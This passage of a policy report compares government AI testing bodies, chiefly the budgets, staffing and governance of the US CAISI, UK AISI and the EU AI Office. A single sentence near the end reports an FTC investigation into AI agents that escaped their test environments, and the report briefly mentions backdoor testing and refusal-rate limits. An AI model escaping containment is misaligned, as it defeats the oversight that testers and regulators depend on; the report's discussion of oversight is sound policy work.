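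The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but gave the AI Office more to do. Before the law passed, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that the proposed delay would not change the office's powers over general-purpose models. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes the office's added role: if one company makes both a model and a product built on it, the office now has sole responsibility for supervising the product. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

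**Staff and money.** In July the office had 145 employees in six teams, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The safety team had not grown since earlier in the year, when Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* put it at 40. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

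With those posts, the two teams and the new staff would total 110 people. Lawfare cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The office is part of a much larger Commission department and has no published annual budget comparable to UK AISI's £60 million. It can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser.

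Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that such a small staff should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. The Commission also has to consider how the US government will react. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to make it pay.

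Most of the large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a voluntary code on how to comply with the act. Meta has not, and X signed only the chapter on safety and security. The signatories have promised to do much of what the law requires, so the office's early work with them may resemble UK AISI's. However, companies may be less open with an office that can fine them.

### Six smaller institutes

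Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and France announced AI safety institutes in 2024 or early 2025. None is a regulator. Most are part of an older organization, so their budgets are hard to separate from that organization's.

| Country | Parent body | Main task | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a ministry | Research on AI risks, partly through universities | C$50 million over five years | No figure announced at launch |
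| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Testing methods and guidance for companies | Part of the agency's budget | Reportedly about 30 in 2025 |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Testing, research and advice on policy | Part of the research institute's budget | About 30 planned at launch |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University's Digital Trust Centre | Research and testing methods | S$50 million for the whole center, over several years | No figure announced at launch |
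| India | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Coordinating research by universities and other partners | 204.6 million rupees over five years for the government's whole program on safe AI | Mostly the partners' staff |
| France | Prime minister's defense and security secretariat, with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate | Coordinating four existing bodies | No separate budget announced at launch | Staff of the four bodies |

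Canada's C$50 million averages C$10 million a year, far less than UK AISI's annual budget. India's funding comes to less than half a million US dollars a year, enough for a set of university projects but not for regular tests of frontier models. The Canadian institute and the American center are both abbreviated CAISI, which can confuse anyone searching for either.

France formed its institute, INESIA, from four existing bodies rather than creating a new organization. They are the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a government office that studies digital platforms. This was quick and cheap, and it gave France experienced testers from the first day. But each body has its own director and priorities, so INESIA has to persuade them to spend time on its work.

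South Korea has gone furthest toward giving its institute a basis in law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, names an AI safety institute, which the science minister "may" operate but is not required to. The testbeds in the American statute on NIST are optional in the same way.

Japan's institute may become the largest of the six. In its AI plan of December 2025, the government called for a much stronger institute, and it reportedly hopes to expand the staff to about 200, the size it attributes to Britain's institute. Japanese law puts little pressure on developers to cooperate, so the larger staff would still depend on developers granting access voluntarily.

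Small institutes can contribute language skills that the big ones lack. A tester in Washington, for example, would struggle to check a model's answers in Malay or Telugu. A model's answers can change with the language, as CAISI found with Kimi K2 Thinking. In 2025 Singapore helped lead joint tests in which institutes from several countries gave models the same tasks in about ten languages.

### Who watches foreign AI

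Few of these governments have an office like the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats, whose mandate includes foreign AI. In the others, agencies that already deal with espionage, hacking or propaganda do this work.

In Britain, GCHQ shares this work with the foreign intelligence service MI6, which recruits informants abroad, and the domestic security service MI5, which investigates threats inside the country. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, said in October that hostile groups and individuals are interested in using AI to scout targets, plan attacks and make biological weapons.

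Organizations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, Burnham told Parliament. Some of the increase may come from victims getting better at recognizing when attackers have used AI, but it is too large to dismiss.

UK AISI adds regular tests of Chinese open-weight models. The committee worries that these cheap models will spread through the British economy before anyone understands the risks, and that nobody will be able to recall them afterward. Like CAISI, UK AISI can't make a bank reveal that it uses one of them.

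**France.** Since 2021, the prime minister's defense and security secretariat has run Viginum, an agency set up to detect foreign digital interference, meaning coordinated attempts from abroad to mislead the French public online. It works from public material, such as websites and social media posts, and does not intercept private messages. In February 2024, it exposed a network of 193 websites that spread Russian propaganda in several countries.

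Viginum studies how foreign groups use AI, while INESIA's partners test models' capabilities. The same secretariat oversees both, so a Viginum analyst who noticed many convincing fake articles could ask the testers which model might have written them. Rapid Response Mechanism Canada, a comparable team in Canada's foreign ministry, watches for foreign manipulation online.

**Taiwan.** The National Security Bureau, Taiwan's main intelligence agency, reviewed five Chinese AI apps in November 2025, with help from police and Justice Ministry investigators. It checked each app against 15 signs of risk, including whether it collected location data, required more permissions than it needed or sent information to servers in China. Alibaba's Tongyi showed 11 of the 15, ByteDance's Doubao and Tencent's Yuanbao 10 each, Baidu's Yiyan 9 and DeepSeek 8.

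The bureau also asked the apps about politics, and some answers described Taiwan as part of China. CAISI could have confirmed this part of the review by downloading a model's weights, but it would have missed most of the rest, because an app's data collection depends on the software around the model.

South Korea's National Intelligence Service warned government agencies about DeepSeek in February 2025. It found that the app collected users' typing patterns, which can help identify a person, and used everything they entered to train its models. It also reported that DeepSeek called kimchi a Korean dish when asked in Korean and a Chinese dish when asked in Chinese.

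The service reached its conclusions within weeks of DeepSeek's sudden popularity, months before CAISI's first assessment. It could work quickly partly because it looked at one app's behavior and gave examples, whereas CAISI compared several models on many benchmarks. Officials can learn of a problem from an example like the kimchi answer, but not how common the problem is.

American AI is also foreign to most of the world. In early 2025, India's finance ministry told its staff not to use AI tools on office devices, naming both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. A government that worries mainly about confidential data leaving the country has reason to treat the two alike.

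### China

China has no single equivalent of CAISI. Several organizations work on AI *anquan*, a Chinese word that means both safety and security.

The most powerful of these bodies is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the administration before it offers the public an AI service that could influence public opinion. By the end of 2024 the administration had registered 302 such services. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can delay a release in this way, and even the EU AI Office does not approve models in advance.

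*Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (2024), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, sets out how a company should test its service. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and may refuse no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The 5 percent limit keeps a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

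The listed risks include discrimination, violations of privacy and content that undermines the state or the socialist system. Part of the political slant that CAISI measured in Chinese models probably comes from the requirement to avoid this last kind of content. A developer that trained the slant out of its model would have trouble registering its service in China.

Research in China on AI dangers such as biological weapons or loss of control takes place mainly in universities and state-backed laboratories. In February 2025 several of them launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The association is a network with no power over companies. Any influence it has comes from its members' advice to the government.

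China watches foreign AI through its intelligence agencies, above all the Ministry of State Security, and through its regulators. The ministry reveals little about what it collects, but it posts warnings to the Chinese public about foreign spying, and some of them concern AI. The Cyberspace Administration has acted more openly. On July 31, 2025, it summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market, contained a backdoor that could be used to track the chip or shut it down. Nvidia denied that it did. The administration published no test results, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it had found anything.

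## How the budgets compare and what the work would cost

Published estimates of the funding gap between the American and British testing institutes vary. Transformer wrote in July 2026 that UK AISI had "almost six times the funding" of CAISI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, put CAISI's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's. The Federation of American Scientists put it at roughly a tenth. The estimates differ mainly because the three sources used different budget figures.

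### A sixth, an eighth or a tenth

Transformer and the Associated Press don't say which British figure they used, but in each case only one of UK AISI's recent annual budgets fits. The table converts pounds at $1.3174, the November 18, 2026 rate given in Financial News' *Public spending rises 5.8% to £1,365.6bn as debt interest falls* (2026), except in the last row, where the Federation of American Scientists used a rate of about $1.25.

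| Source | CAISI's funding | UK AISI's funding | UK AISI's funding divided by CAISI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | $15 million, with half the loan | £66 million ($87 million) | 5.8 |
| ABC News | $10 million, without the loan | £60 million ($79 million) | 7.9 |
| Federation of American Scientists | $10 million, without the loan | £100 million ($125 million) | 12.5 |

Transformer's ratio depends on counting CAISI's loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. Without the loan, CAISI would have had about a ninth of UK AISI's funding. Transformer's figure for UK AISI was also slightly out of date by July. UK AISI's current funding of £60 million is 5.3 times CAISI's, including the loan.

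The Federation of American Scientists' own figures give a twelfth, not a tenth, and they use the British taskforce's initial £100 million. Using UK AISI's £66 million for 2025/26, the fraction would be closer to an eighth.

Exchange rates matter much less. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million in October, or about $1.34 to the pound. At rates from $1.25 to $1.34, UK AISI's £60 million is worth $75 million to $80.5 million, roughly eight times CAISI's appropriation.

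Of the three ratios, an eighth best describes CAISI's budget relative to UK AISI's in late 2026, since the loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026. That figure may soon be too high, because none of the ratios includes the additional £120 million that HM Treasury announced for UK AISI in October. Spread over three years, that money would raise UK AISI's budget to about $132 million a year, and CAISI's $10 million would be a thirteenth of that. If Congress gave CAISI the $27 million that the president requested, the ratio would instead be about a fifth.

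### The main bodies side by side

| Body | Year | Annual budget | Staff | Budget per head | Binding powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | $15 million, a third of it borrowed | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| UK AISI | 2026/27 | $79 million, before the October addition | Reportedly about 200 | About $395,000 | None |
| EU AI Office | 2026 | Unknown | 145 | Unknown | Can demand access to models, fine developers and order withdrawals |
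| Canada's institute | Five-year average | About $7 million | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Japan's institute | 2025 | Unknown | Reportedly about 30 | Unknown | None |
| South Korea's institute | At launch | Unknown | About 30 planned | Unknown | None |
| India's institute | Five-year average | Under $0.5 million, for a wider program | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Bureau of Emerging Threats | Fiscal 2027 request | $3.8 million, without American salaries | Unknown | Unknown | None |
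| NSA's AI Security Center | 2026 | Secret | Unknown | Unknown | None over developers |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Fiscal 2027 Senate bill | $414.2 million, for all export controls | Unknown | Unknown | Can refuse export licenses |

UK AISI is the only body here with both a usable budget figure and a staff figure, but the staff figure is second-hand, from the Japanese government's plans for its own institute. Transformer reports that UK AISI has over three times as many staff as CAISI. If both reports are right, CAISI has fewer than about 67 staff.

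The bodies in the table with more funding don't necessarily have more legal power. The EU AI Office's safety team is much smaller than UK AISI, but the Office is the only one of these testing bodies that can fine a developer. CAISI's appropriation is only about half of 1 percent of the 2026 budget of NIST, its parent agency.

Governments often announce multi-year totals. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* correctly reported in 2025 that £240 million would go to UK AISI, but the money covers four years, so treating it as an annual budget would overstate the institute's funding fourfold. The EU didn't say how long the AI Office's initial budget would last, so Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* assumed five years. If the money had lasted two, the annual figure would have been two and a half times as high.

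**Grants and computing.** Some of UK AISI's money goes to outside researchers, which raises its budget per head without paying for more testers. Free computing lowers that figure. According to DSIT (2026), its Digital Economy Unit pays to expand the public computers that UK AISI uses, so the £60 million understates what Britain spends on the institute's work.

An employee on loan from another agency may appear in one body's headcount and another's payroll. This matters most for institutes like France's, whose staff belong to four existing organizations.

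Britain's figures could also change. DSIT (2025) called its planned allocations a guide and reserved the right to move money between programs and years. The new government then decided to disband DSIT. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, expected the replacement department to need 12 months, or "three generations of frontier AI models", to get going.

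### Pricing the work task by task

Comparisons with Britain can't establish how much CAISI needs. In May 2026 the think tank IFP estimated the cost from the tasks in Howard Lutnick's announcement and the AI Action Plan. It put a "limited" center at $26 million a year and an "equipped" one, able to do all of those tasks, at $84 million.

The limited center would run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models and write baseline standards. It would have a small team to work with international standards bodies but couldn't add AI incidents to industry's standards for emergency response. The equipped center would test more models more often. It would also help the intelligence agencies decide what information to collect on foreign AI projects, and help set up a center where companies such as banks and utilities could report AI-enabled attacks to one another.

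IFP's model starts with the cost of one employee, about $351,000. This is a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other internal costs. IFP took the multiplier from NIST's accounts.

IFP then groups the tasks into four workstreams. Dividing the cost of each by $351,000 gives almost exact whole numbers of people, so these sums evidently cover staff alone. The next rows apply IFP's percentages for everything else:

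| Item | People | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | 10 | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | 70 | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | 39 | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | 29 | $10.2 million |
| Support staff, one for every 6 to 10 of the people above | 15–25 | $5.3–8.8 million |
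| Other overhead, 10 percent of staff costs | | $5.7–6.1 million |
| Contracts and grants, 10 percent of staff costs plus overhead | | $6.3–6.7 million |
| Computing, 8 percent of staff costs plus overhead | | $5.0–5.3 million |
| Total | 163–173 | $74–79 million |

This is $5 million to $10 million short of $84 million. On the same assumptions, the difference would pay for another 11 to 21 people, presumably leaders and other staff not covered by the stated ratios. However, IFP describes its total as "up to" $84 million.

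The total depends most on headcount. Each additional employee adds about $456,000, including a share of overhead, contracts and computing. At that rate, $84 million pays for about 184 people and $26 million for 57, so the difference between the two versions is the cost of roughly 127 people.

Other changes have smaller effects. Doubling the computing budget would add about $6 million. Dropping the separate 10 percent for overhead would save nearly $8 million, and could be justified because the 1.8 multiplier already includes many of NIST's internal costs. Using the lower average salary that NIST plans for its 34 new positions, about $144,000, would cut IFP's total by $22 million.

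However, NIST's full request supports IFP's figure for the cost per employee. The request comes to $472,000 for each new position, slightly more than IFP's $456,000, because NIST would spend less on pay but more on contracts and equipment.

IFP's staffing estimates are harder to defend. IFP spoke with members of leading evaluation organizations, who know the work but may also want governments to do more of it, and compared its estimates with staffing at UK AISI and similar bodies. It describes the resulting budget as "on par with peer organizations", but this is weak evidence that the budget is right, because IFP used those peers' staffing levels to help set it.

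IFP also assumes that new tests can run "for many years before needing major updates", so the 70 people who build them can later move to other work. This looks optimistic, at least in cybersecurity, where UK AISI has already had to build harder simulated networks as models improved. If tests keep going out of date this quickly, CAISI will need large teams to build tests and to run them at the same time.

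The Federation of American Scientists gave a wider estimate for running an expanded center, $67 million to $155 million a year. The center would have 80 to 150 technical staff, similar to the 148 people in IFP's workstreams. But setting it up would cost another $155 million to $275 million, largely because the plan includes a secure computing facility disconnected from outside networks.

The facility would let the center hold a developer's model weights without making them easy for a foreign government to steal. It could be small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, but the security would be expensive and take a long time to build. IFP's model includes about $5 million a year for computing but no construction costs, so its equipped center would still have to test most closed models on the developers' systems or borrow a secure facility from another agency, such as the Department of Energy.

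### Would matching Britain cost $850 million?

IFP also claims that if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does, it would spend $850 million a year. IFP doesn't show its calculation, and official spending totals don't support the figure.

Britain's public sector spent £1,360.1 billion in 2025/26, according to HM Treasury's *PESA 2026*. UK AISI's £66 million was about £1 in every £20,600 of that. The US federal government spent about $7.0 trillion in fiscal 2025, and the same share of that is about $340 million. The Treasury has since raised its total to £1,365.6 billion, Financial News reported, which lowers the US figure by about $1 million.

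The British total includes local government, so it may be fairer to include American states and cities too. All levels of American government spend roughly $11 trillion a year, which would make the equivalent budget about $530 million. Using Britain's lower allocation for 2026/27 would reduce both results.

Counting only part of Britain's spending is one way to get closer to $850 million. British departments' fixed budgets, which leave out most pensions, benefits and debt interest, came to £639.9 billion. Applying UK AISI's share of those budgets to all US federal spending gives about $720 million. IFP may have similarly compared part of one country's budget with the whole of the other's.

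Even $340 million would be 34 times CAISI's appropriation and four times what IFP thinks an equipped center needs. Britain's share of spending gives some indication of its priorities but is little guide to what CAISI should cost, because testing a frontier model costs a large government about the same as a small one.

### Is CAISI underfunded?

The argument that it is underfunded has five premises:

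- The government needs its own expert knowledge of frontier AI.
- CAISI is the right body to provide it.
- CAISI can't do so with its present budget.
- More money would get the missing work done.
- Officials would use the results.

**The need for expertise.** Companies keep much of what they know about their models secret, and IFP argues that officials mostly hear general, sanitized versions. It points to the release of Anthropic's Mythos in spring 2026, when the White House hurriedly set up a task force and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. Weeks later, the cybersecurity agency CISA still had no access to the model. These events suggest that the government was unprepared, but a bigger budget for CAISI might not have gotten CISA access.

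One argument against giving CAISI this work is that other agencies and private organizations already do part of it. The NSA measures models' hacking ability under Executive Order 14409, the Department of Energy knows far more than NIST about nuclear weapons, and companies such as Irregular publish tests of Chinese models. Britain shares some of its results. IFP accepts much of this argument. It budgets few people for general capability tests because industry does them well, expects other agencies to help with weapons tests, and thinks outsiders can do much of the research on backdoors.

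The NSA can keep its results classified, and a private evaluator that depends on developers for access or income may hesitate to embarrass them. A hospital or a state government would therefore still benefit from public tests by an office that sells nothing. This is a reason to fund the work that others can't or won't do, which may cost less than the full $84 million.

By IFP's cost figures, CAISI's present budget of $10 million pays for about 22 people. They would have to cover cyberattacks, biology, chemical weapons, foreign models and standards, and also work with at least five developers. CAISI has nevertheless completed more than 40 evaluations, so it can evidently do a useful part of its job on this budget. Its published reports on Chinese models contain much less on backdoors and adoption, both of which Lutnick told it to study.

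But the gap between tasks and money doesn't by itself show that the budget is too small. Much of IFP's list comes from the AI Action Plan, which isn't binding and didn't have to include funding. The government could close part of the gap by dropping tasks. Running hackathons, for instance, seems less urgent than finding out whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

More money may not be enough to staff CAISI, because AI companies pay far more than NIST plans to. ABC News reported that the center had recently lost staff and had no permanent leader. NIST also left a quarter of its AI money uncommitted in fiscal 2025, so it may struggle to spend a sudden increase well.

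Britain's experience suggests that this problem is manageable. UK AISI has attracted experts for less than companies pay, though it could also offer them access to large computers and a government that listened to them. IFP proposes that CAISI pay senior researchers above the ordinary federal limit and borrow staff from universities and other agencies. It also supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a NIST Foundation to accept private money for fellowships and similar programs. AI companies might be among the donors, which could make CAISI look less independent of the developers it tests.

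Transformer argues that even a budget the size of UK AISI's might not give CAISI the authority to do its job. CAISI had apparently tested one of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the administration restricted them, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision, and a center's findings could be ignored just as easily with a staff of 184 as with a staff of 22.

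This objection is serious, but it applies less to the cheaper parts of the work. Whatever the White House decides, developers can fix flaws CAISI reports to them privately, and companies can read its tests before choosing a model. The case for an increase to about $27 million is therefore strong. That would bring CAISI roughly to IFP's limited version, and most of the money would pay for testing CAISI already knows how to do.

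The case for $84 million depends more on things money can't settle, such as whether CAISI can keep a director and whether other agencies will use its work. Congress could raise the budget in stages and watch how quickly NIST fills the 34 positions. The Federation of American Scientists similarly proposes that the Government Accountability Office independently review an expanded center after three years, and that it be able to recommend a different size.

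## Who controls the US center and where it should sit

CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026, and by November its officials had reportedly been asked to answer informally to a White House office. A larger budget would not have prevented either development. The center's value also depends on who can dismiss its director and who can withhold or ignore its reports. Some lawmakers want to study moving it elsewhere in the government.

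### Independence, influence and permanence

A testing body is independent if nobody outside it can alter or suppress its findings, influential if decision makers use them, and permanent if it would survive a change of government. People who want a "stronger" CAISI may mean any of these, and a body can have one without the others. A university laboratory can publish whatever it finds about a model, even if no official reads it. UK AISI has had direct access to prime ministers, but ministers could close it without a new law.

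Access to officials and independence in publishing can conflict. If CAISI's director joined the meetings where officials decide whether to restrict a model, the director could explain the test results in person, which should give them more weight. But the others would expect the director to keep their discussions private, and perhaps to delay a report that undercut their decision. If the center instead published every result on a fixed date without asking anyone, officials might stop inviting its director.

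A statute that fixes a center's duties protects it from a hostile secretary, but it can also make the center slower to start work on a new danger. A president who can't reshape an office may also give its work to another one. Trump could have assigned the testing of models' cyber capabilities to the NSA and other agencies in June 2026 even if CAISI had had its own statute.

### Two directors in three months

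Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as the center's director on Monday, April 20, 2026, and lost the job that Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) summarizes a Washington Post story in which unnamed people said the White House pushed him out. They said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which had been fighting with the administration for months.

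The Commerce Department's version is milder. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department chose Chris Fall while Burns was still going through onboarding. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. That official was also unnamed, so neither explanation is on the record. The two accounts agree that the administration chose Burns and replaced him within days, but not on who made the decision.

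A former Anthropic researcher would have had an obvious conflict of interest as director whenever the center tested an Anthropic model. The usual remedy is for directors to recuse themselves from such tests. Few people understand frontier models well without having worked for a company that builds them, so a center that excluded former employees of those companies would have trouble finding a qualified director.

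Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, resigned on July 20 after three months. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed his departure on the record in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Quartz (2026) noted that the department gave no reason. An unnamed department official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. In his August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna cited reports that the White House had ousted both men, but he also wrote that Fall had resigned. The evidence that the White House forced out Burns is much stronger than the evidence that it forced out Fall.

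Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, became acting director of the center. He had taken over as director of NIST three weeks earlier and still runs that agency. In July the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by November 8. An acting director with another full-time job has less time to defend the center, and probably less standing to refuse a request from the White House.

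### The deleted page and the publication halt

In May the Commerce Department removed the web page announcing the center's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The link first showed an error message and later led to the center's general website, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. Nobody explained the removal. Neither the department nor the White House immediately answered Reuters' questions, and the three companies made no public statement.

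Axios noted that news reports the day before the announcement had described a White House debate about requiring clearance for new models. Officials may have worried that the agreements looked like the start of such a system, though this is only a guess. The deletion doesn't show that the agreements ended, and Transformer reported that testing continued.

The order to stop publishing reports, which became public in June, threatened the center's independence more directly. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo. At the time, officials worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

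The only on-record comment in Gizmodo's account is from Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, who avoided the subject and told the Journal that "numerous agencies" contribute to Trump's AI agenda. The Federal Register text of Executive Order 14409 contains no instruction to stop publishing. Cairncross works in the White House and doesn't run any part of NIST, so his instruction would formally have needed the backing of the president or the commerce secretary.

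Security is a plausible reason for holding back some reports. A detailed account of how an unreleased American model breaks into networks could help attackers, as well as foreign spies deciding which company's weights to steal. This reason is weaker for a Chinese model that anyone can download, although criminals could still use a report to find the free model that is best at hacking. The center's later publications fit this distinction, since it resumed assessments of Chinese models in July.

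Rivalry between agencies may also have played a part. Some officials told the Journal that Trump's order had a new group do work that CAISI was already doing. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and for Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, whose department shares the lead on the new testing process. An official could sincerely worry about security and also want a competing office to keep quiet.

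Senator Ted Budd evidently thought the White House was responsible. Budd (2026) addressed his letter about the halt to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and merely copied Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Budd agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical. He asked the White House to let the two bodies work together and to allow publication "to the extent possible", because outside researchers build on the center's results and businesses use them to avoid unsafe Chinese models.

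If the Journal's sources are right, officials outside the center suppressed its findings for at least several weeks. None of these accounts alleges that anyone changed a result.

### The Mythos and Fable decisions

Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to a limited group of organizations, which used it to look for security flaws. The company released a public version with more safeguards in the second week of June. By June 15, Mythos and a related model, Fable, were offline because the administration had imposed export controls on them.

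The Commerce Department formally made that decision. Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle among people close to the president, including Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Lutnick apparently had less influence, even though his department issued the controls.

Fall reportedly received a briefing on the technical capabilities involved, and his staff at CAISI seem to have tested a model days before it went offline. But Politico's list of seven officials who took part in the White House's first discussions about Mythos included Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, and not Fall or anyone else from NIST. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

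Personal relations seem to have mattered more than test results. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) attributed the shutdown to personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration. An unnamed White House official told Axios that "our hands were tied", while someone close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to fix the problem.

People outside the center also pushed to restore access. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic, according to Transformer, while Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council argued for terms that suited the industry. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Wiles, who rarely dealt with the details of AI policy, became involved after hearing Bessent's concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial system. Cairncross was holding his own technical meetings and had clashed with Bessent.

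Nearly all of this comes from anonymous sources, and people who describe a power struggle to reporters may exaggerate their own side's importance. CAISI's tests may also have confirmed what officials already believed, and so had little effect on the decision. To measure the center's influence, an outsider would need to know whether a different test result would have changed the outcome.

The center may have gained some influence since then. Transformer reported in July that the center was expected to play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards the White House was preparing. Reuters wrote in October that the center had a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release.

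### Reporting to the White House

The administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, The Information reported on October 12, citing a White House official. The three would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' summary of the story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the White House.

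A senior Commerce Department official gave The Information a different account of the background, saying that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the center jointly with him. That would have been in April, the month Burns lost his job. Both officials' accounts could be true, though each favored the official's own side, with the White House fixing a problem in one and the secretary offering to share control in the other.

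The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in a November 8 story carried by ABC News. Two former government officials, who remained anonymous to protect current staff, said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story doesn't name the office or mention three people moving, so it may describe the same plan or a scaled-down version of it. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center.

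No published order or memorandum sets out the arrangement. Formally, the center still answers to NIST's director and, above him, to the commerce secretary. No statute makes it independent, though the Associated Press calls it an "independent division" of the department.

Supporters of closer ties think such ties could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Executive Order 14409 supports the point about prominence. The NSA's director must consult Kratsios, Cairncross and others before deciding whether a model has crossed the government's cyber threshold, but need not consult NIST. If CAISI's senior staff worked for Kratsios and Cairncross, they would have a direct way to bring their test results into that decision.

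There is less evidence about how the new arrangement would affect CAISI's funding. The president had already requested a larger budget for the center before anyone reported the arrangement. Still, White House officials who relied on the center would have more reason to fight for its money. An early sign that they were doing so would be a White House request to exempt the center from the spending limits in the next stopgap funding law.

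Critics fear that the White House could politicize the center's work, or that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the AI industry. Cairncross's reported role gives these fears some basis, because the arrangement would put some of the center's leaders under an official who had reportedly ordered it to stop publishing. Even without an order, a tester who expects an angry call from the White House may soften a sentence or choose a less awkward model to test.

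Informality makes these problems worse. An employee who gets conflicting instructions from Raman and from a White House aide has no document showing which to follow. If a report disappears, Lutnick can tell Congress that he didn't stop it. The administration could reduce this risk and keep much of the benefit of closer ties by writing down who may instruct the center and who must approve its reports.

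### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 in a post on his social media platform. He described its job as "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America ahead in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). It is also meant to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

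Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management

They report to Trump and Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members. Neither list includes Lutnick, Raman, Kratsios or Cairncross, the four officials with the closest formal or reported connection to CAISI.

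When the Force was announced, it had no statutory authority, budget or place in government (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) also noted that Trump had not said what powers it would have. The White House told the Associated Press in November that Trump had formally established the Force, but the resulting story describes no new powers.

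No published document gives the Force authority over CAISI. Clayton coordinates the intelligence agencies, and NIST isn't one of them. If he wanted the center to test a particular model or hold back a report, he could ask it to, or persuade Trump to instruct Lutnick. Going through Trump may work, since the Force's members have better access to him than a small office inside NIST does.

Some members could affect the center through their own jobs. Kupor's agency oversees federal hiring, so he could make it easier for CAISI to recruit. Stan reported that Ferguson's agency, the FTC, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the research group METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments. If CAISI began sharing its test results with a task force that includes Ferguson, the two companies might wonder whether he could use what they had shared with CAISI against them.

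Trump has also commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks joined after leaving his White House post. CAISI could supply much of the evidence for that report, but no public document requires the council to ask for it.

### What a statute would protect

Transformer argues that writing CAISI into law would help protect it from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. The second claim is stronger, because under the AI Security and Innovation Act the commerce secretary would still appoint the director, and could presumably dismiss one as quickly as Burns lost the job. The center would last longer, but its leaders and reports would need separate protection.

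Congress could provide some of that protection by requiring the center to publish each assessment within, say, 60 days. The requirement would need exceptions for classified material and companies' secrets. Congress could also require officials to give the congressional committees a written reason for withholding a report. A fixed term for the director would also help, as long as the law limited the grounds for dismissal.

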